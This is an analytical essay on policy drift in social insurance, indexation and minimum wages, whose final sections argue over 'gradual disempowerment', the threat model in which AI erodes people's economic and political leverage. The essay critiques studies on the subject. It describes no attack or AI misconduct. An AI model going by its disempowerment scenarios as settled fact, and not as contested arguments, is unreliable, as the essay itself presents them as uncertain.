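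Social Security Disability Insurance, which pays people who can no longer work, grew from supporting 0.18 per cent of adults in 1957 to 4.7 per cent in 2016. Some of this growth was drift, as the workforce aged, more women earned entitlements, and jobs for less educated men disappeared. But Congress also passed a law in 1984 that made it harder to end people's benefits and required new standards for judging claims. Officials then began to give more weight to whether an applicant could realistically hold a job. Both the rules and their interpretation changed, so by Galvin and Hacker's definition this is their least convincing example of drift.

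The programme's growth brought it more supporters, including disability lawyers and organisations for people with particular conditions. Business groups that had opposed it in the 1950s mostly lost interest. A new coalition of disability activists and small-government conservatives wanted to help disabled people live independently. It couldn't agree on rebuilding the programme, so it instead backed the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, a separate law that requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers.

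The two laws fit together badly, and employers' lawyers have argued that anyone who qualifies for disability insurance must be unable to work and so has no right to adjustments that would help her do her job. In 1999 the Supreme Court left lower courts to decide the question case by case. The pressure for reform later eased for reasons unrelated to either law. In 2019 the insurance programme's trustees projected that its fund could pay full benefits until 2052, twenty years later than they had estimated the year before.

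### How Medicare came to cover prescription drugs

When Medicare began in 1965, it didn't cover the prescription drugs that people took at home. That gap mattered more as doctors came to use drugs for treatments that had once required a hospital or hadn't existed. Congress added drug coverage in 1988 but repealed it the next year, after better-off pensioners objected to a new tax that helped pay for it. *A Political History of Medicare and Prescription Drug Coverage*, by Oliver, Lee and Lipton, found that drug coverage usually depended on what happened to wider Medicare reforms. Deficits, divided government and a long argument over the role of private insurers also held it back. *Historical Perspective on Adding Drugs to Medicare*, by Santangelo, described four decades of defeats before George W. Bush signed a drug benefit into law in December 2003.

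A Republican president and Congress did this even though many in their party had long resisted a larger Medicare. In *Policy drift and its reversal*, Shpaizman used the case to explain why politicians who favour drift sometimes end it. They do so when keeping the old rule becomes politically risky, and only if they can limit how much they give up. They also try to avoid blame, to keep their supporters and soften the opposition.

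The 2003 law fits this account well. Both candidates had promised drug coverage in the 2000 presidential election, and Bush would face voters again in 2004. His party controlled Congress and could write the terms. The law had private insurers provide the benefit and barred the government from negotiating prices with drug companies. The standard plan also had a large gap in coverage. In 2006, its first year, a patient paid the first $250 of her drug costs and a quarter of the next $2,000. She then paid the full cost until her own spending reached $3,600, after which the plan covered nearly all of the rest. Someone who needed $4,000 worth of drugs paid $2,500, plus premiums.

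One case can't show how often fear of voters will move politicians to act, and pensioners are unusually numerous and attentive voters. The people who gained from drift still decided what kind of repair it would be, because they acted while they were in power. Congress later voted to close the gap in stages, and in 2022 it allowed the government to negotiate some drug prices. The same law capped what patients pay for covered drugs at $2,000 a year from 2025, sixty years after Medicare began.

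## Does automatic updating prevent drift?

Medicare's drug benefit took decades to win because nothing in the original law allowed for changes in medicine. When a protection is a sum of money, legislators can avoid such a wait by writing future updates into the law. This indexation prevents much of the erosion from inflation, but how much depends on the index and on whether later governments change it.

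### Reversing the default

If prices rise by 3 per cent and nobody acts, a fixed benefit of 100 buys what about 97 bought before. A benefit tied to prices rises to 103 and keeps its value.

Indexation also changes who has to get a bill through the veto points. Without it, people who want to restore a benefit's value must pass a bill, which had a 24 per cent chance of becoming law in the earlier example. Indexation shifts those odds to people who want to stop the increases. If the $255 death benefit had been indexed, the stalemate that let inflation erode it would have preserved its value.

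Automatic updating makes it harder for a government to cut a benefit by leaving the amount unchanged, but legislators can still vote to lower an indexed benefit or narrow who can claim it. Some indexation laws also let a government delay an increase or propose a different one.

### Which index?

The table tracks a benefit of 100 over 20 years. In 16 ordinary years, prices rise by 2 per cent and wages by 3.5 per cent. In the other four, prices rise by 8 per cent and wages by 4 per cent.

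| Rule | Sum paid after 20 years | What it buys (start = 100) | Compared with the average wage (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indexation | 100 | 54 | 49 |
| Prices, up to 3% a year | 155 | 83 | 76 |
| Prices | 187 | 100 | 92 |
| Wages | 203 | 109 | 100 |
| Prices or wages, whichever rises more each year | 236 | 126 | 116 |

The cap makes no difference in the 16 ordinary years, so it could look harmless for a long time. The benefit then loses 17 per cent of its real value in the four bad years, and nothing in the rule restores the loss. The last rule follows wages in ordinary years and prices in bad ones, so the benefit ends up well ahead of both wages and prices.

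Governments have often chosen the cheaper index. Italy switched its pensions from wage to price indexation in 1992, France in 1993 and Austria in 2004 (Hohnerlein, 2019, *Pension indexation for retirees revisited*). The choice matters more as people spend longer in retirement, because a price-indexed pension has more time to fall behind wages. Between 1970 and 2014, the average time Europeans drew a pension rose from 15 to 22 years for women and from 11 to 18 for men.

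*The More It Changes, the More It Stays the Same?*, a chapter on automatic indexing in American tax and pension law, argues that an index can keep a policy the same only "by some metric". Choosing the metric is a political decision that can be worth more to recipients than many explicit reforms.

### Why politicians give up the choice

Without indexation, politicians can vote for a popular increase before an election and take credit for it. In *Automatic Government*, Weaver (1988) asked why American legislators had given up so many of these chances. By then, programmes that made up more than a third of the federal budget had some form of indexation. Weaver studied Social Security, food stamps, congressional pay, dairy price supports, the minimum wage and income tax brackets.

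Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians want to avoid blame even more than they want credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. An automatic rule spares a legislator from voting on benefits every year. She may win thanks for voting for an increase, but a rival can always promise a bigger one, and voters may blame her if the increase is too small or the deficit grows.

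Social Security is the best-known case of automatic updating. In the few years before 1972, Congress raised benefits three times, by more than 40 per cent in total, while prices rose by 27 per cent, according to Hodges's *The cost of living it up*. Richard Nixon had asked for automatic adjustments in his *Special Message to the Congress on Social Security* (1969). In the summer of 1972, Senator Frank Church attached two provisions to a bill to extend the Treasury's borrowing authority, which was about to run out. One raised benefits by 20 per cent immediately, and the other created automatic annual increases from 1975. The Social Security Administration's *1972 COLA Amendments* records votes of 302 to 35 in the House and 78 to 3 in the Senate.

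According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Faces Dilemma on Retiree Cost-of-Living Hike* (1985), both parties wanted to protect the elderly from inflation and remove the temptation to vote for large increases in election years. Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee responsible for Social Security, recalled warning colleagues that they were "giving up a good political plum". This only partly fits Weaver's account. Legislators gave up future credit, but they first took credit for a 20 per cent increase in an election year. Some also expected indexation to save money, which is a different motive from avoiding blame.

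Automatic updating of Social Security did not save money. Inflation reached double digits in the 1970s, and the wages taxed to fund the program mostly rose more slowly than prices. Because of a quirk in the calculation, benefits rose by 108 per cent in ten years while the cost of living rose by 78 per cent, so benefits bought about 17 per cent more. Congress had to raise payroll taxes substantially in 1977 and 1983.

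Weaver's account better explains what happened next. In 1985 Congress considered skipping one annual increase, which would have saved $6.8 billion. Senate Republicans needed every vote to reduce the increases, and the Institute for Policy Innovation's *Price Indexing* describes how Pete Wilson, who was in hospital for surgery, came to the Senate floor on a gurney to vote. The House refused to agree. Democrats ran advertisements about the vote in 1986, and the Republicans lost the Senate. History News Network quotes a Republican staff member concluding that Social Security was "the one area of spending that you must not touch". Other things also affected that election, but indexation had forced the senators to vote for a cut that inflation would once have produced without a vote.

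Automatic rules have been less durable when they lower benefits. Weaver (2011), in *The Politics of Automatic Stabilization Mechanisms in Public Pension Programs*, studied formulas in Canada, Sweden and Germany that trim pensions or raise contributions when a system's finances weaken. He found that politicians tend to weaken such formulas when the losses would be large or an election is near. For example, Helmut Kohl's government tied German pensions to life expectancy in 1997, but the next government withdrew the rule. Changing the default therefore seems to help recipients more than it helps governments that want to save money, because voters can blame politicians for letting an automatic cut go ahead.

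### How the triple lock raises spending

Britain's triple lock shows how an automatic rule can also make a programme grow. Suppose prices rise by 6 per cent and earnings by 2 per cent in one year, then prices rise by 2 per cent and earnings by 6 per cent the next. Over the two years, prices and earnings each rise by 8.1 per cent, but the pension rises by the higher figure each year, for a total of 12.4 per cent. It is then 4 per cent ahead of both and stays there.

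The full basic state pension rose by 60 per cent, from £97.65 a week in April 2010 to £156.20 in April 2023, while prices rose by about 42 per cent and average earnings by about 40 per cent. In 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility estimated that by 2029–30 the triple lock would cost £15.5 billion a year, about three times what the government had originally expected. That figure resulted from a fixed rule and from inflation and wage growth that were less stable than the rule's designers had assumed, rather than from a minister's decision. A policy with an indexation rule can therefore drift too, in this case by becoming more generous.

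The government overrode the rule once. In 2021, average earnings appeared to be growing by 8.3 per cent, mainly because many people were returning to full pay after the pandemic. Parliament suspended the link to earnings for one year, and pensions rose by 3.1 per cent in April 2022, in line with inflation the previous September. Prices that April were 9 per cent higher than a year earlier, and pensioners waited until April 2023 for an increase of 10.1 per cent. An ordinary price link with the same timing would have left the same gap, because it also uses past inflation.

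### Belgium and the Netherlands in 2022

Belgium and the Netherlands have similar welfare states, but only Belgium indexes nearly all wages and benefits automatically. *Silent Elements of Policy Change* (Cantillon, Lemmens and colleagues, 2024) compares how the two countries responded to inflation in 2022, when it averaged 10.3 per cent in Belgium and 11.6 per cent in the Netherlands.

Belgian social benefits and public sector wages rose by 2 per cent in April, July, September and December, or 8.2 per cent in total, without much political discussion. Some private sector workers got the same increases. Others get one adjustment a year, so they waited until January 2023 and then received more than 10 per cent.

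After Dutch unions and employers agreed to wage restraint in 1982, automatic indexation disappeared from virtually every collective agreement. The Dutch minimum wage still follows negotiated wages, and most benefits follow the minimum wage. This arrangement protects people only if negotiated wages keep up with prices, which they did not do in 2022. So the government raised the minimum wage by 10.15 per cent in January 2023, including 8.05 per cent on top of the usual adjustment. Ministers at first left the state pension out of the extra increase, and included it only after both houses of parliament objected.

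Cantillon and colleagues, citing studies by the OECD and the European Commission, report that real wages and benefits hardly fell in Belgium but did fall in the Netherlands. The Dutch government spent more on emergency help, 3.03 per cent of national income against 1.82 per cent in Belgium. But the Belgian figure leaves out the cost of indexation, which employers and taxpayers paid, so the comparison doesn't show that indexation was cheaper.

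Indexation was not enough for poor households in Belgium. They spend a larger share of their income on energy, and energy prices rose much faster than other prices, so a general increase of 8 per cent didn't cover their bills. The government extended a reduced energy tariff to about 400,000 more households.

The difference between the countries is also much smaller over several decades. Belgian governments skipped some index increases in the 1980s and later based indexation on a "health index" that leaves out tobacco, alcohol and petrol. Since 1996 they have limited wage growth to roughly what they expect in neighbouring countries. Apart from the first years after the 1982 agreement, average real wages followed a very similar path in both countries up to 2021. Belgian indexation seems to have protected people from a sudden shock more than it raised their wages in the long run.

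A comparison within Belgium is more informative because it holds the country constant. In January 2020, Flanders replaced the price indexation of its child benefit with a fixed increase of 2 per cent a year. In 2022 it split that increase into two halves, paid in September and December. The basic child benefit rose by 2 per cent in a year when other Belgian benefits rose by 8.2 per cent. The Christian Democrats wanted full indexation, but their coalition partners said it would cost too much.

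Other countries had automatic rules that worked less well. Danish benefits follow earlier wage growth, and CEFAU's *Proposal for an Alternative Benefit Indexation Mechanism* reports that recipients' real incomes fell in 2022 and have not returned to their previous level. *Comparing Social Policy Responses to the Cost-of-Living Crisis* (Béland, Cantillon and colleagues, 2024) reviews responses across Europe and North America. It concludes that a badly designed formula can still let a benefit drift, and that a benefit with no formula can keep its value if politicians keep voting to raise it.

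### Should an automatic rule make the decision?

People also disagree about whether indexation is good for democracy, because it takes a recurring decision away from elected politicians. Five concerns come up in this debate.

One argument for indexation is that it makes real cuts harder to disguise. Without it, a minister can exploit money illusion, the tendency to overlook inflation, by announcing an "increase" of 2 per cent when inflation is 5 per cent, or by saying that she is protecting a benefit when she leaves it unchanged. If the law already requires a 5 per cent increase, she has to propose paying less and explain why.

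The risk of neglect is another argument for automatic updating. Without it, busy legislators must repeatedly raise a benefit to preserve its value, and they have little to gain from doing so for unpopular groups. Sweden's daily allowance for refugees who cannot work did not change between 1994 and 2023, and inflation reduced its value by nearly 40 per cent without anyone having to decide on a cut.

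Critics worry that automatic updating reduces governments' discretion. If large parts of the budget rise automatically, a government that needs to save money will cut whatever is left, even if voters would have preferred it to cut something else. This is a real drawback, but every government inherits laws and commitments from earlier ones, and it can still change an indexing rule by passing a new law.

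One concern is that nobody takes responsibility for what an automatic rule costs. Weaver feared that voters would hold politicians to account for maintaining a particular benefit rather than for governing responsibly. The cost of the triple lock partly supports this concern. But politicians can disown the decline of a frozen benefit just as easily.

Finally, automatic updating may take pensions off the political agenda, because it gives legislators less reason to debate what pensions are for. An introduction to Ball (1973), *Social Security Amendments of 1972*, describes 1972 as the end of Social Security's steady expansion. That is consistent with this concern, but slower economic growth explains it at least as well. Letting benefits erode until recipients complain would also be a harsh way to preserve the debate, and the people with the least influence would wait longest.

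One compromise is to index benefits to whatever measure fits their stated purpose, but let governments pause or adjust an increase if they publish their reasons. Britain did roughly this when it suspended the earnings link in 2021. Ministers gave a reason that people could check, and the suspension ended after a year.

Britain's frozen tax thresholds are a harder test, because ministers have announced and defended each override of the normal increase, yet the freeze runs until 2031. A government can override an index repeatedly, and justifying each override separately does not show how the losses add up. The compromise would be stronger if each override expired after a year and the government had to publish the total loss to a typical recipient since the first override.

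Public justification does not guarantee that a benefit will survive either. Michel Barnier openly defended paying French pensioners less than full indexation, and his government fell soon afterwards, but a minister who openly proposed freezing the allowance for refugees might gain votes. The compromise makes cuts easier to see and contest, which is a good reason to adopt it, but benefits for popular groups will still be safer than benefits for unpopular ones.

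### Risks that an index misses

An index changes only the number it applies to, so indexing Supplemental Security Income payments did nothing for people excluded by the program's frozen savings limit. Legislators can index a policy to things other than prices and wages. Sweden adjusts its pensions for life expectancy, and a tax system could in principle respond automatically to a measure of inequality. But someone has to foresee the change, find a reliable way to measure it and decide in advance how the policy should respond. In 1965, Medicare's administrators could not have used a formula to determine which drugs people would one day take at home, or who should pay for them. Filling such a gap takes a new law, which has to get past every veto point.

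### Repealing the index

In 2025, Missouri's legislature repealed the yearly indexed increases in the state's minimum wage, which voters had first approved in 2006. About 58 per cent of voters had chosen to keep the indexing in 2024, as part of the measure that raised the minimum to $15. Business groups objected to the cost, and Governor Mike Kehoe signed the repeal that July. It left the rise to $15 in January 2026 in place.

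The repeal was as visible as any cut, with a recorded vote and a governor's signature. But it lowered no one's pay that day, and its effects will grow slowly. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, Missouri's $15 minimum will buy in 2036 what $11.16 bought in 2026, without another vote by legislators.

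## Could AI erode people's leverage while their formal rights stay in place?

Missouri's minimum wage, whether or not it is indexed, only helps people whom somebody wants to employ. Similarly, the right to strike does little for workers whose employer can manage without them. People have leverage when employers, states or other institutions need their work, taxes, service or consent. Some AI researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. This resembles drift because people could keep their formal rights while getting less from them.

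### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that there are two reasons economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want. First, people steer institutions explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Second, institutions need people. A firm can't operate without workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This influence is implicit, because people have it without trying to use it. A government that lets its workforce become sick or uneducated will collect less tax, even if nobody votes against it.

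In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Farmers, drivers and baristas work for pay to supply a cup of coffee, and the customer buys it with money from her own job.

AI could break this link. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be able to do that other work too. Employers would then need fewer people, and households would have less to spend unless they had another source of income. The explicit controls would also weaken, since a company has little to fear from a boycott by people who can't afford its products.

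Competition would drive the change even if nobody wanted people to lose influence. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to a faster rival, and a government may fear falling behind other countries. Employing people involves payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI. People also have less reason to train for jobs that AI may soon do, which gives employers another reason to choose AI.

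Culture is the third part of the argument. An ideology has always needed people to spread it, so one that destroyed its followers would tend to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, that limit weakens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that grew rich from AI could also spend some of the money on lobbying against such taxes.

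This is an argument about incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how much influence people have lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, which a war, a financial crash or voters could interrupt. The claim that the loss would be permanent also needs more support than the claim that it would happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

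### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people may become richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. If they start with all of the economy's income, and their income doubles while the economy grows tenfold, they end up with a fifth of it. They can buy twice as much as before, but they no longer make most spending decisions. A pensioner whose pension keeps up with prices but not with wages is in a milder version of this position.

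Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped them make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Under absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or firms might stop making goods for customers with little money. Entertainment could still be cheap and plentiful while housing became unaffordable.

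Wages would not give a reliable warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Rising wages therefore don't refute the hypothesis, which makes it harder to test. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other measures, such as labour's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation.

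### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state lives largely on income from resources such as oil rather than taxes from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research suggesting that governments expanded education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. A ruler with oil money needs less from the public and can use it to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits might have a similarly weak reason to listen to its citizens.

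*Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for a "token tax" on AI, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But the tax would replace revenue that workers used to provide, making the state less dependent on workers.

The paper's claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is also too strong. The Saudi and Omani governments have used oil income to give citizens public jobs, subsidies and services. These two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

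Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969 and still is one. The comparison may therefore be better evidence about states whose rulers never depended much on taxpayers than about democracies that stop depending on them. But Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs most of them to work. No democracy has yet stopped needing its citizens' labour, so neither Norway nor Saudi Arabia can settle the question.

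### Three protections

Drift is easier to look for in a particular law than in "human influence" as a whole. The table applies the elements of drift to three enacted protections, assuming that AI replaces much human work.

| | Right to strike | Social insurance funded from wages | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule that stays fixed** | Workers may stop work together | A set percentage of wages goes to the fund | Adult citizens choose the government |
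| **What changes around it** | AI can do the strikers' work | Wages become a smaller share of output | The state needs people less, and AI prepares its decisions |
| **Resulting loss** | A strike costs the employer less | The fund gets a smaller share of output | Elections affect less of what the government does |
| **Possible update** | Limit the use of AI to replace strikers | Tax something besides wages | Hard to specify |

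The right to strike fits the definition of policy drift fairly well. Its purpose is documented, since the American labour law of 1935 lists "inequality of bargaining power" among the problems it was meant to address. Suppose a strike stops all of a firm's work and costs it $1 million a day. If AI could keep 80 per cent of the work going, the strike would cost the firm $200,000 a day, while the strikers would lose as much pay as before.

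American employers can already replace many strikers permanently, so AI would make an old weakness in the law worse. Lawmakers could update the law to ban replacing strikers with AI, but the ban would do nothing at a new company that had never employed people for that work. Kulveit and colleagues predict that unions will lose leverage in this way, but they offer no data on strikes.

### A payroll tax when wages shrink

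Social insurance is the clearest case because the rule contains a number. Payroll taxes provided 91.3 per cent of Social Security's revenue in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

As an illustration, take a country with a 12 per cent payroll tax on all labour income. The revenue as a share of output is the tax rate multiplied by labour's share:

- If labour receives 60 per cent of output, the tax raises 0.12 × 0.60, or 7.2 per cent of output.
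- If labour receives 40 per cent, it raises 0.12 × 0.40, or 4.8 per cent.

The fund's share of output has fallen by a third without any change to the rules. To restore it, legislators could raise the tax to 18 per cent. But that would make human workers more expensive and give employers another reason to replace them. Legislators could avoid this by taxing something other than wages.

The fund could still take in more money. If output grew by 50 per cent while labour's share fell from 60 to 40 per cent, the tax would raise as much as before. If output doubled, it would raise a third more. Whether that was enough would depend on what the fund had promised and how many people claimed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that payroll tax revenue would fall just as displaced workers put more strain on the programmes it pays for.

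The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) explains that the American Social Security tax applies to earnings only up to a maximum, which rises with average wages. If AI replaces a lawyer who earns twice that maximum, Social Security loses tax on only half of her salary. Income tax has no such limit, so the rest of the federal budget could be hurt more than Social Security if AI mainly replaced well-paid people.

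Retired people would not see this drift in their monthly payments at first, because the payments are indexed to prices, but the fund would run down. It is already running down for reasons that predate AI, chiefly an ageing population. CRFB's *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) says that the retirement fund will run out in 2032 and that benefits will then automatically fall by 22 per cent unless Congress acts. Years of inaction would end in a large loss on a predictable date, the kind of loss that French pensioners and American insurance customers fought hardest.

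### Is the tax base shrinking?

Labour's share of output in American businesses outside farming had fallen to 52.7 per cent by the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy. *Productivity and Costs* does not attribute the fall to AI, and much of the decline happened before today's AI systems existed.

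ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, argues that AI will not destroy the tax base. It starts with labour's share at 57 per cent and total tax revenue at about $4.7 trillion. With normal growth, labour's share would have to drop to roughly 52 per cent in a single year for revenue to fall below its starting level, and growth would restore the revenue a year later. Over the previous 73 years, labour's share fell by an average of only 0.1 points a year.

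This is a good reply to anyone who expects tax revenue to collapse, but it mostly doesn't address the argument about leverage. That argument depends on the share of a government's revenue that comes from people's work. If that share falls, a government could need its workers less even while collecting more money than ever.

In *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, Wenger (2026) is more worried about the American budget. Taxes on labour bring in about two-thirds of federal revenue, and AI could displace an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of working hours over 15 years, with lawyers, analysts and software developers among the hardest hit. The effect on revenue depends on whether displaced workers find other jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices.

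Bastani, Graetz and colleagues modelled the European Union in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026). Governments there tax labour income at 37.0 per cent and capital income at 19.6 per cent on average, so when one per cent of total income moves from labour to capital, they lose tax revenue worth about 0.17 per cent of total income. In the main scenario, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. The economy grows by 12 per cent, but government deficits rise by nearly 1 per cent of output if public services expand with people's demand for them. If governments keep services at their present level, deficits fall by about 1.5 per cent of output.

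In this model, European governments can easily afford today's services but not services that keep up with a richer society. Benefits indexed to prices or wages would shrink as a share of output, and in every EU-wide scenario the savings would exceed the added pressure on government budgets. A government could balance its budget by leaving the indexing rules unchanged while recipients fell further behind everyone else. That would be ordinary policy drift, with AI as the change in circumstances. Bastani and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts, and they don't predict what governments will choose.

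Labour's share might also recover. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), it dips as AI spreads and then settles anywhere from about 40 to 67 per cent, depending on how many new tasks appear for people. The simulation can't show where in that range a real economy would end up.

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) shows that, at the theoretical extreme, the maximum share of output that a government can raise from labour taxes approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100 per cent. They recommend relying on consumption taxes at first. If AI systems later used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best rate for this tax is about 4 per cent a year, equal to the rate at which people discount the future.

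There is therefore a workable way to update the tax rules, which meets one of the conditions for calling a failure to update them drift. But the new taxes would replace only the money. A worker who pays for her own insurance through her job has some leverage over the employer and the government that need her work, and she would lose that leverage even if a tax on AI paid for the same insurance.

### Does a vote need leverage behind it?

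The vote is the hardest of the three protections to classify. Its main legal effect would stay the same, because a majority could still remove a government. But Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to matter less because politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems for advice, for drafting laws and for interpreting existing ones.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses Chinese history to describe how this could happen. Tang dynasty emperors wanted military orders to move faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and eventually had more power than the chancellor. The emperor still made the final decision, but he based it on the information they gave him. An AI system that summarises evidence and drafts policy for a minister could have a similar influence without any ambition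 of its own.

Niu also found that, from 2016 to 2024, countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures. These governments may have had fewer failures, or they may have dealt with them internally, where voters couldn't see them. The comparison can't show which, and it doesn't measure whether elections have lost influence.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that other kinds of power have backed up people's votes. A government that ignored an election would risk strikes, unpaid taxes, and police or soldiers who refused orders. If AI did the work of citizens, police and soldiers, ignoring voters or taking away their rights would be less risky. But that would mean openly breaking or changing the rules, so it would not be drift. On this argument, voting would still work until someone powerful wanted to get rid of it.

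Pensioners are a reason to doubt that people need economic leverage for their votes to protect them. Most pensioners no longer work, but their votes seem to have protected them quite well. They forced the British government to restore most winter fuel payments, and a French government fell after trying to hold down their pensions. But they live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Pensioners' success shows that one group can stay powerful when its labour isn't needed, but not that an entire population could.

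It is also unclear what updating the vote would mean. Legislators could require officials to make certain decisions without AI, or require AI advice to be understandable. They can restore a minimum wage to its old real value, but people have never agreed on how much of government elections should control, so there is no similar benchmark for the vote.

### Where the idea of drift stops fitting

Much of people's leverage came from being needed, for example as accountants or army recruits, and was never a legal protection. No legislature promised that those needs would last, so there was no policy with an original purpose, and nothing to update. Even employer health insurance in the United States is a clearer case of policy drift, because Congress considered a specific plan to repair it.

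Congress could restore the $255 death benefit by passing one law. But if competition drives disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a country that restricted AI on its own might lose wealth and military power to countries that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect such restrictions to be mostly stopgaps without international coordination.

Legislators would still bear some responsibility. Taxing labour more heavily than capital encourages firms to replace people, and leaving those taxes unchanged would speed up the process that competition had started. "Drift" describes that failure well, but not the whole loss of leverage.

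Past drift has also been reversible because the people who lost from it could still vote, organise and give money. But drift in American labour law weakened the unions that most wanted to update it. Gradual disempowerment would similarly weaken nearly everyone's ability to reverse drift.

### Short-sighted policy as the main cause

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) gives inaction a much larger role. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible risks. Sahoo calls it the "primary mechanism" of gradual disempowerment once AI systems help governments allocate resources.

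The argument has three stages. First, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make dramatic problems seem more urgent. Institutions then move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and hand more decisions to AI because people seem slow. Finally, the values built into those AI systems become outdated, but officials no longer have the skill to challenge those values. Throughout, people still vote and legislatures still pass budgets.

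Sahoo turns part of this into an equation for C, the capacity of people in an institution to question and change what AI recommends:

C next year = C this year × (1 − δD − α)

Here D is the share of decisions handed to AI, δ is the yearly loss of capacity from delegating, and α is an extra loss that applies only in years when people don't use their skills. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, based on studies of outsourcing and skill loss. If an institution delegated everything, its capacity would fall by 17 per cent a year, to about 6 per cent of the original level after 15 years. Sahoo estimates that recovery becomes unrealistic after 15 to 20 years with these values, and after 8 to 50 years with others.

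Sahoo considers the result robust because every version reaches this point. But nothing in the equation lets capacity grow, so it can only fall or stay the same, even if an institution hires and trains new experts. The eventual loss comes from the form of the equation, and changing δ and α only changes how long it takes.

The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of total federal spending. The percentages can't be right as described, because $150 billion was only about 5 per cent of federal spending in 2007. Governments also made little use of modern AI for nearly all of that period, so at most the figures show that prevention can lose funding to emergencies without AI.

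Sahoo acknowledges that one country's budget can't validate the model and that the values of δ and α are very uncertain. Short-sightedness is still a plausible contributor, and it fits the earlier evidence that busy legislators neglect laws that need upkeep. But the equation contains no rival firms or countries, so it can't show that short-sightedness matters more than the competition that worries Kulveit and colleagues. If competition is the main cause, even a far-sighted government might let the loss happen because acting alone would put it at too great a disadvantage.

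## Would people resist a loss of leverage to AI?

Voters could still push a reluctant government to act on AI, but only if enough of them objected while they still had leverage. They might not, because losing leverage may not feel like a loss, and some of the lost jobs may be jobs that are never created. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, and in November 2026 voters in many towns turned against the data centres that run it.

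### Losses that don't feel like losses

Suppose a firm would need six months to replace an analyst and would lose $60,000 worth of work if she quit. The firm has a good reason to keep her happy. Then it buys an AI system that could take over most of her job the next day, and the cost of losing her drops to $5,000. Her salary stays the same, or may even rise if the system makes her more productive. She finds out that she has lost leverage only when she asks for a raise or the firm decides to cut her pay.

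If her reference point is last year's salary, she has lost nothing. A household whose income doubles while its share of the economy shrinks is in a similar position, especially if AI also gives it cheap tutoring or legal advice. The gains are real and easy to see, but no bill or payslip records how much less an employer or a government needs the household.

Jobs can also disappear without layoffs. Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees, and each year a quarter of them leave or are promoted. It normally hires 25 replacements a year. If it hires only 15, it will have about 77 juniors after three years.

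If the firm had dismissed 23 people on one day, they would have known each other and known whom to blame. The people it would otherwise have hired don't know that they would have got the job. They receive rejections, as applicants always have, and can't tell whether AI, high interest rates or a better candidate was responsible. They have no job to strike from and usually no union. They have also missed out on a job rather than lost one, and people tend to mind a missed gain less than a loss.

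### Are employers hiring fewer young people?

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by "exposure", a rating of how much of the work a language model could speed up.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent. The change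 showed up in the number of jobs rather than in base pay, so young people who did get these jobs had little reason to complain.

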